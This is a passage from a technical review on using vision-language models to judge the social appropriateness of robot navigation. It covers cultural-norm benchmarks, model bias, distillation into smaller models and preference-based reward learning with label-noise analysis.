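*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares four language models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of everyday behaviour on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The survey covered 150 scenarios, combining 15 behaviours, such as talking, kissing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. Each model estimated the average rating in each society. All four were too strict on average, by 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.32 for GPT-5, 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and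 0.64 for GPT-5.4. Within each society, the models also spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they could rate mildly awkward behaviour as plainly unacceptable.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), by Sunny Rai, Jinyi Kuang and colleagues, studies what people expect to happen after someone breaks a norm. Its dataset, NormReact, contains 450 written situations of this kind. People and models answered the same 16 questions about what the offender would feel, how strangers, acquaintances and close friends would react, and which reactions would be appropriate. An article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait*, reports results for six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All six predicted more disapproval, confrontation, gossip and avoidance than people did, especially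 where people expected bystanders to do nothing. The models also agreed less with people as social distance grew, which matters for a robot whose bystanders are mostly strangers.

A judge that expects too many reactions is not necessarily too strict about the behaviour itself. People rated 78% of the NormReact situations as socially inappropriate, but they may disapprove of something without doing anything about it, like the pedestrian who silently steps aside. The participants also often expected gossip while considering it the wrong response. Asking a VLM how bystanders *would* react to a robot is therefore different from asking how they *should* react, and neither answer shows exactly how acceptable the robot's action was.

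Some models are more lenient about norms than people are, and others are stricter. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenarios in which a personal preference conflicts with a local norm, and had models choose which one the person follows. In one scenario, a guest in India would rather start eating while the food is hot than wait for the host. They also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of the scenarios, both what they would do and what would be appropriate. Qwen, GPT and Llama models chose the norm more often than people did. OLMo chose the preference much more often than people did, and DeepSeek and Mistral came closest to the human rate.

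The full benchmark, however, used a differently worded question and many more scenarios. On it, GPT and Llama were the two most permissive models, while Mistral almost always chose the norm. A developer therefore cannot measure a model's strictness once and use that measurement to correct every later verdict. The developer would have to measure it with the question and the kind of scene that the robot's training will use.

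Models also accepted breaking a norm more readily for preferences about identity, health or safety than for preferences about habit or convenience. Most relaxed the norm further when both people involved preferred to ignore it, but Mistral did not. A judge that behaves like Mistral may still penalise the robot for passing between the two colleagues in the corridor, even if both wave it through.

Models were also poor at recognising which scenarios divide people. Borah and colleagues compared how much people disagreed about a scenario with how much a model's answers changed when it took on different personas. The best correlation was 0.24, so a model's firm verdict is little evidence that the people in the room would agree.

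### Applying one society's norm in another

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests models on cultural norms using 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ only in a culturally relevant detail. In Japan, for example, a gift plate decorated with four fish is offensive because the word for four sounds like the word for death, while a plate with three fish has no special meaning. The model sees one image at a time with the country's name and must classify the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly.

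The norms come from three written collections. Image generators produced most of the pictures, and 7.2% of the pairs use photographs found online. Three people from the relevant country labelled each pair, and the researchers kept the 38.6% of candidates that passed their checks, which included majority agreement on the labels.

Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 21 VLMs, with 25.3% of pairs correct. Guessing each image independently would get 1/3 × 1/3 = 11.1%, and six models scored lower. The researchers also tested twelve models with a written description of the image, either alongside the image or in place of it. The table shows five of these models.

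| Model | Pairs right, image | Pairs right, image and description | Pairs right, description only | F1 for inappropriate behaviour, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% | 20.5 |
| Average of twelve | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% | – |

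GPT-5.2's score doubled when it was given written descriptions, but it still got more than half of the pairs wrong, which suggests that misreading the images was not the only problem. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is a bigger barrier than perception, but they caution that the comparison does not fully separate the two. Some of the remaining errors may also come from the labels, since the benchmark could count a label as correct even if one of three local annotators disagreed with it.

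The pair score does not directly measure how well a model would judge a robot. In 63.7% of the pairs, one image shows culturally significant behaviour and the other shows neutral behaviour. Neither is wrong, so a judge that confused them would do little harm. The last column is more worrying because GPT-5.2 has an F1 score of only 17.9 for inappropriate behaviour. About 18% of the images show such behaviour, so a program that called every image inappropriate would score about 31. Unless GPT-5.2 was right less often than chance when it answered "inappropriate", it recognised fewer than one in five of the inappropriate images. As a judge, it would often approve behaviour that local people reject.

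The models were weakest on Kenya and India, where 17 of the 21 scored below their own average, followed by Indonesia, where 16 did. Fifteen also fell below their average on the United States, as many as on China, Peru and Vietnam, though the American figure rests on only 92 pairs. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France were relatively easy. These results only partly fit Yerukola and colleagues' description of a difficulty with cultures of the Global South. Robots' cameras produce only real photographs, which were the hardest images for most models. Gemini's overall F1 score, for example, fell from 58.4 on generated images to 37.0 on real photographs.

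Training narrowed the gap a little. Yerukola and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 64,000 generated images with explanations. One model's pair score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, and the other's from 19.6% to 26.7%. The gains were largest in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but the smaller model got worse on Argentina.

Eriksson and colleagues studied cultural differences without images. For each scenario, they compared how much the ratings varied between societies:

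compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies ÷ spread of the survey averages across societies.

The standard deviation across societies in the four models' estimates was only 0.43 to 0.49 times the real one, so the estimates made societies look less than half as different as they are. The estimates were also often wrong about which societies were strict. For an average scenario, their correlation with survey results across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

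Stretching the model's estimates apart to correct the flattening would probably make them worse. Squared error is smallest when the compression equals the correlation between the estimates and the truth. For GPT-5 that would be a compression of about 0.27, but the actual value is 0.49, so its estimates already differ too much given how weakly they track which societies are stricter. Rescaling cannot add the missing information about those differences.

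The models did better on behaviour that people consider vulgar, such as kissing and flirting, than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. The norms that apply to robots mostly concern ordinary matters, such as where to stand, when to pass and how long to wait. People seldom write about these, so the correlation for robot behaviour may be even lower.

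Video adds gestures and tone of voice. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television series. Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted a norm for each clip and said whether the characters followed it, and three annotators from the relevant culture checked every draft. They changed 18 to 26% of the entries for the American series and 42 to 53% for the Chinese ones.

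The researchers then tested seven smaller, open models on 542 items, each a clip paired with a norm, on which annotators largely agreed. When the characters had followed the norm, the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones. For example, a model that judged 70% of these Chinese clips correctly would judge about 79% of the American ones correctly. For violations, Varimalla and colleagues found no clear difference, though the Chinese set had few of them. A judge with this weakness would tend to label behavior that people in China consider polite as a violation. This is the opposite of GPT-5.2's leniency in NormViz, so the direction of the error may depend on the model and the material.

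In both countries, the models were worse at citing gestures and expressions as evidence than at citing spoken words, but a robot driving past people often has only gestures to judge by.

### Naming the country and stating the norm

Naming the country in the prompt, for example by adding "in Kenya", is not enough to prevent these errors. The prompts in NormViz and in Eriksson and colleagues' study already named the country, and the results described above were still poor. The name helps only if the model has learned how people there behave and can apply that knowledge to the scene.

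Leaving out the society does change the models' answers. When Eriksson and colleagues did not specify one, the models' ratings resembled their own estimates for the United States, which were the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. Americans' real ratings were a less close match, ranking only between 4th and 24th among those of the 90 societies.

Asking in the local language helped somewhat, raising the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and removing 22 to 69% of the compression shortfall. But when the researchers tested four societies in each of four languages, the added variation matched the real differences more closely for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

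A person's country is also only a rough guide to what they find appropriate. In the study by Borah and colleagues, participants disagreed most when judging scenarios set in their own country. Giving the models a participant's age and gender as well as their country did not reliably bring the models' judgments closer to people's, which is discouraging for attempts to predict one person's ratings.

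The alternative is to tell the model the norm, as Song and colleagues did when they instructed GPT-4V to pass people on the right. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general version with text. One language model, with 9 billion parameters, reads a situation and lists the norms that apply. A second, with 4 billion parameters and no extra training, then answers the user's question with those norms in its prompt. The researchers trained the first model on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, using situations in which somebody follows the norm, breaks it or has yet to act.

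Answers to SafeWorld, a set of questions that involve culture, were scored on coverage and faithfulness. Coverage is the share of answers that mention at least one of the reference norms. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference.

| Norms in the prompt | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Looked up in the training data (two search methods) | 49.1% and 50.9% | 27.8% and 30.8% |
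| Written by the untrained model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Written by the trained model | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Looked-up norms did not help, so the norms have to fit the situation. About five-sixths of the gain in coverage came from having a model write the norms, whether or not the model was trained. In a human check of 50 scenarios, an untrained model with a few examples in its prompt achieved slightly higher coverage than the trained one (75% against 73%).

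Coverage measures whether an answer mentions a norm, not whether its verdict is right, and mentioning a norm is easy when the prompt has just stated it. On a multiple-choice test of social knowledge, stating the norms raised accuracy from 94.0% to 97.7%, a much smaller improvement, although there was little room for a larger one. NORMCRAFT also uses no images. A model judging a robot's behavior would still have to recognize that a norm applies to the people in the scene and decide how serious the breach is.

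For a robot that works in one building, a developer could ask the people there about their norms instead of using the generator. A short list of their answers ("keep left", "don't enter the prayer room") would probably be more reliable than anything a model infers from the country's name, but it would not cover situations that nobody thought to list.

### The appearance of bystanders

A judge could also apply different standards to different people in the same place. Concern about this in robotics goes back to 2022, when Andrew Hundt and colleagues studied a robot that used CLIP, a neural network that matches images with captions. TRT World reported that the researchers gave the robot blocks with human faces on them and 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor in the brown box". The robot picked men 8% more often than women. It identified Black men as "criminals" 10% more often than white men,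 and it was less likely to pick women of any ethnicity as "doctors". Nothing in a picture of a face shows that someone is a doctor or a criminal, and Hundt argued that a well-designed system would have refused such commands.

The study gives reason for caution about today's judges but doesn't directly measure them. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image, whereas a current VLM can reason about a scene or decline to answer. The commands also required the robot to guess occupations, which a judge of social appropriateness doesn't need to do. But a judge could still let a robot pass closer to one person than to another, or treat a man's raised hand as a threat and a woman's as a greeting.

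A researcher could test this with the NormViz method of changing one detail at a time, by keeping the robot, the distances and the gestures the same, replacing only the person, and comparing the verdicts. NormViz itself cannot be used for this test, because Yerukola and colleagues told the model that wrote their image descriptions to leave out children and faces.

Borah and colleagues report that in written scenarios, country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, but age by only 1% and gender by only 0.7%. These results may not apply to photographs, because a model can easily disregard a written label such as "older woman", while a photograph conveys age, gender, skin colour and dress together. Unequal treatment can also occur without a stereotype. For example, a model that treats everyone as adult height will let the robot pass too close to children.

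### Whether human norms apply to robots

Apart from the eleven robot clips in EgoNormia, all these norms are about how people behave towards other people, so a judge could apply them perfectly and still misjudge a robot's behaviour.

People may expect more of a robot than of a person. Someone who squeezes past a conversation may be late for a meeting, and the others can sympathise, but they may expect a robot to wait unless its errand is urgent. They may also expect more because a robot carries cameras and may be heavy and hard to predict. In other respects, people may expect less. Few would feel insulted if a delivery robot failed to greet them. MannersDB's raters also preferred very close conversations, which would be odd with a human stranger.

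The older models that Wachowiak and colleagues tested did not reproduce such differences between people and robots. In the most relevant new test, people and current VLMs would judge the same scenes twice, once with a robot and once with a person in its place.

Going back to human raters may not avoid these errors, because raters also come from particular societies. MannersDB recruited English speakers, and EgoNormia's annotators and SocialNav-SUB's raters were all from the United States. In the survey of 90 societies, students made up 70% of the average sample. When a VLM disagrees with such raters, it may be wrong, or it may have applied a norm that would be right in another society.

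Agreement with human raters can also mislead. A model that defaults to what it has learned of American manners may match American raters closely, but a developer in Nairobi can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the model's judgments, or the raters', reflect what bothers people there.

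## How verdicts are turned into training for a robot

VLM-Social-Nav acts on each verdict immediately and does not store it. Training instead uses many verdicts to shape a model that the robot can run quickly. One method is distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the judge's answers. The other is to fit a reward model to the verdicts and use reinforcement learning to search for behaviour that scores well. Unlike a distilled model, which chooses among the kinds of options the judge saw, reinforcement learning can arrive at behaviour that the judge was never shown.

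### A small model that copies GPT-4o's choices

The most complete example of distillation is the system that Fang and colleagues built for a legged Spot robot. GPT-4o was too slow to use while driving, so it served as the teacher for a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the student. The researchers made the training examples from SCAND recordings:

1. They took one frame per second and dropped the frames without people.
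2. They estimated where the human driver was heading from the next six seconds of driving, shifted that direction at random by up to 10 degrees, and set a goal 13 to 14.5 metres away.
3. A planner computed routes to the goal that avoided obstacles. It sent some of them through scattered intermediate points, because considerate routes are often detours and an ordinary planner returns only the shortest path. It then grouped similar routes and kept three to six.
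4. A program drew the numbered routes on the image. GPT-4o received the image with depth information and had to choose the route that best followed common social conventions. It described each route in a sentence, named its choice and gave a one-sentence reason.

This produced 4,851 examples for training and 574 for validation, equivalent to about an hour and a half of driving. The student learned to write the same answers by reducing

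loss = −Σ log p(next word of GPT-4o's answer, given the image, the question and the words before it).

The chosen route's number is one word in an answer of perhaps a hundred. A student can therefore reach a fairly low loss by describing routes well and still choose badly, as one of Xiao and Yamasaki's models did. The answer also names the route before giving the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the choice. The student receives only the colour image, so it has to estimate distance from the picture where GPT-4o relied on depth information.

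Each example has only one correct route, whereas Wang and colleagues use sets of acceptable actions. A route that GPT-4o almost chose therefore counts as no better than one that cuts through a conversation.

The student model runs on a server, so its choice of route can be out of date by the time it reaches the robot. The robot's program therefore follows whichever current route is closest to that choice and leaves collision avoidance to a separate controller.

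### The tests on Spot

Fang and colleagues staged four situations with people who stood or walked as instructed. In the first, someone on a ladder wiped a glass wall. In the others, two people talked while walking near a third, two people took photographs, and several people queued at a vending machine. The researchers ran each method three times per situation and recorded five measures:

- time to reach the goal, with a limit of 90 seconds;
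- time spent within 0.25 metres of anyone;
- time spent facing a pedestrian, counted within 3 metres and a 30-degree cone;
- time spent in a "social zone", which was a square with 1.8-metre sides around the ladder and, elsewhere, the area between the people talking, photographing or queuing;
- the largest share of a social zone that the robot covered at any moment.

The five baselines included VLM-Social-Nav. G-MPC predicts how groups will move, and AttnGraph-RL is a reinforcement-learning policy designed to keep out of people's intended paths. ViNT is a general visual navigation model whose training data included SCAND. GSON uses a VLM to identify which people form a group and drives around them. The table gives results for the ladder and the walking conversation.

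| Method | Ladder: time to goal (s) | Ladder: time in zone (s) | Ladder: largest share of zone covered | Talking: time to goal (s) | Talking: time within 0.25 m (s) | Talking: time facing someone (s) | Talking: time in zone (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-MPC | 54.6 | 8.4 | 13.2% | 68.1 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| AttnGraph-RL | 29.1 | 5.7 | 17.0% | not reached | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| ViNT | 46.2 | 12.3 | 17.0% | 47.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
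| VLM-Social-Nav | 32.2 | 0.7 | 2.9% | not reached | 5.0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| GSON | 30.4 | 8.3 | 17.0% | 38.3 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | 28.5 | 0 | 0% | 28.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

Near the ladder, only AttnGraph-RL came within 0.25 metres of the person (for 3.8 seconds) or faced them (for 1.8 seconds), and it also hit the ladder. The 17% in the table means that the whole robot was inside the zone, because Spot covers 0.55 square metres and the zone covers 3.24.

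According to the paper, the new system also stayed out of the social zones in the photography and queuing scenes. GSON failed once in the photography scene and passed behind the person posing in the other two runs. In the queuing scene, ViNT tried to go around the line and got stuck against a wall, and VLM-Social-Nav kept turning right until it was stuck in front of an obstacle.

Time in the social zone can be a misleading measure. VLM-Social-Nav scored zero, the best possible result, in the walking conversation, even though it had stopped and rotated in front of a pedestrian. The researchers say they used fixed zones instead of asking people because many social situations follow common patterns and the zones reduce dependence on subjective surveys. That is reasonable for a ladder, where the danger is falling objects or people, but less convincing for a conversation, where the problem is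 that people mind what the robot does.

None of these measures shows how well the student learned from its teacher. Fang and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed on the 574 validation examples, and they did not compare the student's choices with people's. Their study with 54 participants tested a VLM before the full system existed. The closest they came to a comparison was an experiment that shortened the drawn routes to 1.2 metres, so that choosing a route amounted to choosing a direction. The choices then matched VLM-Social-Nav's direction in 33 of 37 cases. This suggests that much of the advantage over VLM-Social-Nav came from seeing longer routes rather than from better social judgement.

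The planner also contributed to the results. In a separate test on ten scenes, before any VLM was involved, 39% of its routes crossed a group when it ignored people's future movement, and 9% did when it predicted that movement 2.4 seconds ahead. Isolating the effect of distillation would require running the same robot with the untrained Qwen model or with a random choice among the routes, and the paper reports neither.

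### ViLAM: answers turned into a map

A student model can produce an attention map instead of words. In *ViLAM*, Elnoor, Weerakoon and colleagues (2025) distilled GPT-4o's answers into such a map, a grid over the camera image with high values where the robot should be careful. They marked left, centre and right regions on about 10,000 SCAND images and asked GPT-4o how likely each region was to become crowded. They then made one map per image from the answers.

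The student started as a copy of VANP, an existing model that had learned from robot recordings which parts of an image matter for driving. Training adjusted a small set of added parameters to increase

(1 − λ) × similarity(student's map, VANP's map) + λ × similarity(student's map, GPT-4o's map),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, treated as long lists of numbers. The weight λ sets how far the student moves from what VANP already knew towards GPT-4o's answers. While driving, a planner of the same type as in VLM-Social-Nav projects each candidate motion onto the map and takes the highest value along the way as its social cost. This makes brushing past a busy spot for a moment as costly as driving through it for several seconds.

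Elnoor and colleagues tested ViLAM on a wheeled Husky robot in four settings, ten times each. The robot reached the goal without freezing or colliding in 36 of 40 runs, compared with 20 when the same planner used VANP's original map. Because the planner was the same, this difference is good evidence that the additional training helped. A planner using only lidar also succeeded in 20 runs, and CoNVOI, which queries a VLM over the internet as it drives, succeeded in 25. ViLAM updates about 20 times a second on a laptop.

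The evidence of social learning is weaker here, because many of the failures involved kerbs, a fence or poor light. The only measure related to manners was how far the robot's path strayed from one that a person had driven by remote control. On that measure (the Fréchet distance, averaged over the four settings; lower is better), ViLAM scored 0.86, CoNVOI 1.02 and VANP's map 1.96.

GPT-4o was also asked to forecast crowding, not to judge social appropriateness. The space between the two colleagues in the corridor is unlikely to become crowded, so a student model that had learned GPT-4o's answers perfectly could mark it as a good place to drive.

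### From preference labels to a reward

The second route usually begins with preference labels, but training needs a number for each behaviour. The standard way to get one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every behaviour has a positive strength s, and the chance that the judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B).

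Writing each strength as s = exp(r) lets the reward r be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when the difference is 1. For a clip of several steps, r is the sum of the rewards at each step, so a label on a whole clip can teach the model something about individual moments.

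The reward model is a neural network that takes a behaviour and returns r. Fitting it means making the observed labels as probable as possible. If y is 1 when the judge preferred A and 0 when it preferred B, the loss for one pair is

loss = −y × log P − (1 − y) × log(1 − P), with P = P(A preferred to B).

Suppose the network gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, so P is 0.73. If A is labelled the better option (y = 1), the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If B is labelled the better option (y = 0), the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The slope of the loss with respect to r_A is P − y, which is −0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the second correction is nearly three times as strong.

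Contradictory labels are useful because they keep the fitted gap in reward finite. If the judge prefers A in seven of ten similar pairs, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85. If it prefers A every time, no finite gap fits best, and the gap grows until something else in training stops it. People who disagree about a scene will produce mixed labels, but a VLM at temperature zero may give the same label ten times even when its preference is very slight. A large gap in the fitted reward can therefore reflect the judge's consistency rather than how much anyone would mind.

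### How reinforcement learning uses the reward

Once fitted, the reward model stands in for the judge, and it answers fast enough to score every step of every simulated drive. The policy then learns to increase its expected total,

total = Σ γᵗ × (task reward at step t + λ × fitted social reward at step t),

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count a little less, and λ sets the weight of manners against progress. As the policy changes, the developer can have the judge compare samples of its new behaviour and refit the reward model.

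In the corridor scene, with invented numbers, the fitted social rewards are −1.0 for driving between the colleagues, 0.6 for going behind one of them and 0.8 for waiting. The penalties for lost time are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. If the social reward is weighted by λ = 1, the totals are −1.0, 0.5 and −0.1, so the policy learns to go behind. With λ = 0.05, they are −0.05, −0.07 and −0.86, so the policy learns to drive between the colleagues, although the reward model still ranks that option last. The labels can't be used to choose λ unless the judge also weighed the lost time.

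Preference labels also leave the general level of the reward undetermined. If the judge always compares clips of equal length, adding 1 to the reward of every step changes none of the predicted preferences. But when a drive ends at the goal, the change affects what the robot learns, because every extra step on the way adds to its total reward. A robot could therefore learn to dawdle even if the reward model fits every label perfectly. Developers have to set the reward level some other way, for instance with a time penalty.

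### VLM feedback on tasks that are not social

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) introduced the use of a VLM to supply the preference labels for this procedure. The developer writes a description of the task. The VLM receives two images from the robot's attempts and describes how well each achieves the goal. It then receives a second prompt containing that description and returns a label of 0 or 1 for the image it prefers, or −1 for no preference. Pairs labeled −1 are discarded. The program adds the remaining labels to a growing collection and fits the reward model to it, as described above, while the policy trains.

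The tasks in *RL-VLM-F* were not social, and adapting its method to social behaviour would take more than rewording the question. A single image can show whether an object is where it should be, but the judge would need pairs of clips to compare social behaviour. Discarding undecided pairs could also remove useful training information, since "no clear preference" may mean that both behaviours are fine.

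*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces comparisons with absolute ratings, in a method named ERL-VLM, and argues that this makes more effective use of the VLM's feedback. Ratings would help set the level of the reward, which comparisons leave open, because they record whether both behaviours were good or both were bad. But whole-number ratings produce ties, as in the office example. ERL-VLM was tested on continuous control, following instructions to navigate, and handling objects with a real robot arm or similar machine. None of these tasks was social either, so the results do not show whether ratings or comparisons work better for judging manners.

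### Social labels from other sources

Three recent systems train robots on labels about social behaviour that do not come from a VLM's verdicts. One of them, *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines a VLM, a social reward and reinforcement learning. For 1.2 million images, people outlined the areas where pedestrians may walk, such as pavements and crossings but not lawns or traffic lanes. A Qwen model larger than SocialNav's own VLM wrote 825,000 explanations of navigation decisions, so part of the training is distillation. SocialNav's VLM learned from both the outlines and the explanations, and a second network learned from recorded and simulated drives to turn the VLM's output into movement.

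Reinforcement learning came last and adjusted only that second network. Its social reward is

2 ÷ (1 + exp(−(d − d_expert) ÷ 0.5)),

where d is the path's average distance in metres from the nearest forbidden ground, and d_expert is the same figure for a reference path. A path with the same clearance as the reference earns 1.0, and one with half a metre less earns 0.54. The program reads the distances off a map of the simulated city, which comes from the labels on the city's 3D models. No VLM judges anything at this stage. The map records types of ground, so a robot that drives between two people talking on a pavement would apparently lose nothing.

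The experiments do show how much depends on what the reward contains. Guo and colleagues measured the share of each route that lay on permitted ground, counting failed runs as zero:

| Training | Runs that reached the goal | Distance on permitted ground |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without the social reward | 84.7% | 61.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with it | 86.1% | 82.5% |

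Reinforcement learning with the social reward raised the imitation-trained robot's result by about four points. Without that reward, it lowered the result by about 17 points, as the robot took shortcuts across ground it had previously avoided. Training a considerate policy further on task success alone may therefore make it much less considerate.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to labels that a fixed set of rules produces. The program compares two 15-step segments of simulated driving. If only one contains a collision, the other gets a label of 0.9. Otherwise the segment that made more progress towards the goal gets

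0.7 ± up to 0.08,

with the adjustment depending on how often each robot entered a danger zone around a pedestrian. These soft labels keep the reward gaps finite: 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 and 0.7 to one of 0.85. But the adjustment is too small to change the order. If neither robot hits anyone, the one that got slightly further wins even if it crowded people the whole way, because its label cannot fall below about 0.62.

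Chen and colleagues trained policies on 2,000 such comparisons using three offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from recorded driving without trying new actions. The pedestrians were six simulated agents that follow a formula to avoid collisions. The table shows the share of 500 test runs in which the robot reached the goal.

| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
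| Written by hand | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Human preference labels | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| A method meant to tolerate faulty labels | 92.2% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| Fixed rules (SPLC) | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results from human labels to annotators' subjectivity. The experiment can't establish this, because it measured success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to what the rules reward. The annotators may have preferred something these measures don't capture, such as a wider berth. The learning method mattered as much as the labels. The same hand-written reward led to success in 93% of runs with one method and 36% with another, so a robot's bad behavior may come from the learning method rather than a badly fitted reward. With IQL, the differences between the rewards are small enough to be due to chance.

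*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) used labels from eight people. They worked with 187,920 SCAND images, each with four possible paths: the one the driver took, one towards a spot that an annotator had clicked (or a full stop), and others made by rotating the driver's path. Annotators compared the paths in pairs and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Four paths form six pairs, which gives 1,127,520 comparisons in total. If each pair needed one judgement, each person would make about 141,000, which would take about 78 hours at two seconds per judgement.

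For each image, CHOP takes the path that won the most comparisons and trains an existing navigation model to reproduce it. This discards how the other three paths ranked. CHOP does not use a reward model, although preference pairs can be used to train one. In tests on recorded images, the number of predicted paths with less than a robot's width of clearance fell from 2,453 to 897 for the best of three models. On a four-legged robot in three indoor settings, that model's success rate rose from 0% to 20% in the first, 80% to 100% in the second, and 0% to 100% in the third, though a weaker model, ViNT, did not improve.

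The drivers in SCAND's demonstrations seldom stopped, but annotators often chose stopping in crowded or unclear scenes. After training on these preferences, the robots sometimes stopped and waited where the original models had collided. They had learned a behaviour that was rare in the demonstrations. The researchers measured only success, clearance, collisions and progress along the route, so they don't know whether people found the waiting considerate or obstructive.

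| System | Source of the labels | Training | Social measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o chooses a route | Distillation | Time near or facing people, intrusion into set zones |
| Elnoor and colleagues | GPT-4o predicts crowding | Distillation into a map | Distance from a human-driven path |
| Guo and colleagues | People outline permitted ground; a city map supplies the reward | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Share of distance and time on permitted ground |
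| Chen and colleagues | Fixed rules | Reward model, then offline reinforcement learning | None apart from collisions |
| Seneviratne and colleagues | Eight people compare paths | Imitation of the preferred path | Clearance, collisions, distance from the preferred path |

### Reinforcement learning on a VLM's social verdicts

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no robot policy trained by reinforcement learning directly from a VLM's verdicts on social appropriateness, but the searches were too limited to rule one out. Cai and colleagues write in their June 2026 survey that VLMs can produce reward-like scores. However, their examples of learned rewards are not specific to social navigation, and their main social example, VLM-Social-Nav, does not involve any training.

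Some systems come close to training on a judge's verdicts. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025), which is separate from Guo and colleagues' similarly named system, uses reinforcement learning to improve a small VLM that chooses socially compliant actions. Its reward is based on semantic similarity, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and the paper does not describe this reward as a judge's verdict.

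*Think When It Matters* (2026) combines a VLM with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but a formula, not the VLM, supplies the policy's social penalty during training. On the robot, a program tracks the share of recent moments in which the nearest person was more than 1.0 metre away, and the VLM takes over when that share falls below a threshold. If the program uses the last ten moments and a threshold of 0.8, the VLM takes over after someone has been within a metre for three of them. In the corridor, the robot might already be between the two colleagues by then.

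A direct test could use existing methods. Seneviratne and colleagues note that a VLM could replace their annotators without changing the procedure, and SPLC shows that 2,000 comparisons can be enough to fit a usable reward. Judging that many pairs with two prompts each, as in RL-VLM-F, and in both orders would take 8,000 queries, or less than seven hours at three seconds per query. Query time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

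A more likely one is the simulator, because a VLM can judge only what the simulated people do. SPLC's pedestrians follow a collision-avoidance formula. Guo and colleagues' benchmark looks far more realistic, but its pedestrians walk or run along their own routes and do not cooperate with the robot. If simulated people never hold a conversation, wave a robot through or step back in annoyance, the judge has little to assess beyond distances, which a formula already measures.

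## What the judge's errors do to the trained robot

Suppose nine in ten people would rather see the delivery robot go behind one of the two colleagues than drive between them. A judge labels many pairs of robot behaviors like these and gets some of them wrong. The effect on the robot depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in one kind of scene.

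### Random errors shrink the reward

If the judge reverses a fraction e of its labels at random, a true preference p appears in the labels as

observed preference = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p.

If an error-free judge would prefer one behavior with probability p = 0.9, and the actual judge reverses that preference with probability e = 0.2, the actual judge prefers the behavior with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the errors reduce it from log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74 ÷ 0.26) = 1.05.

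The detour still earns the higher social reward, as it does whenever e is below 0.5. But the robot is also rewarded for progress. Suppose driving between the colleagues saves time worth 1.5 on the same scale. A robot trained on accurate labels goes around them, because the detour's advantage of 2.20 is more than 1.5. A robot trained on the noisy labels drives between them, because the advantage it learns is only 0.74. Collecting more of the noisy labels doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of 0.74 more precise, and the correct value is 2.20.

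Strong preferences lose the most:

| People who prefer the detour | True reward gap | Fitted gap, e = 0.1 | Fitted gap, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
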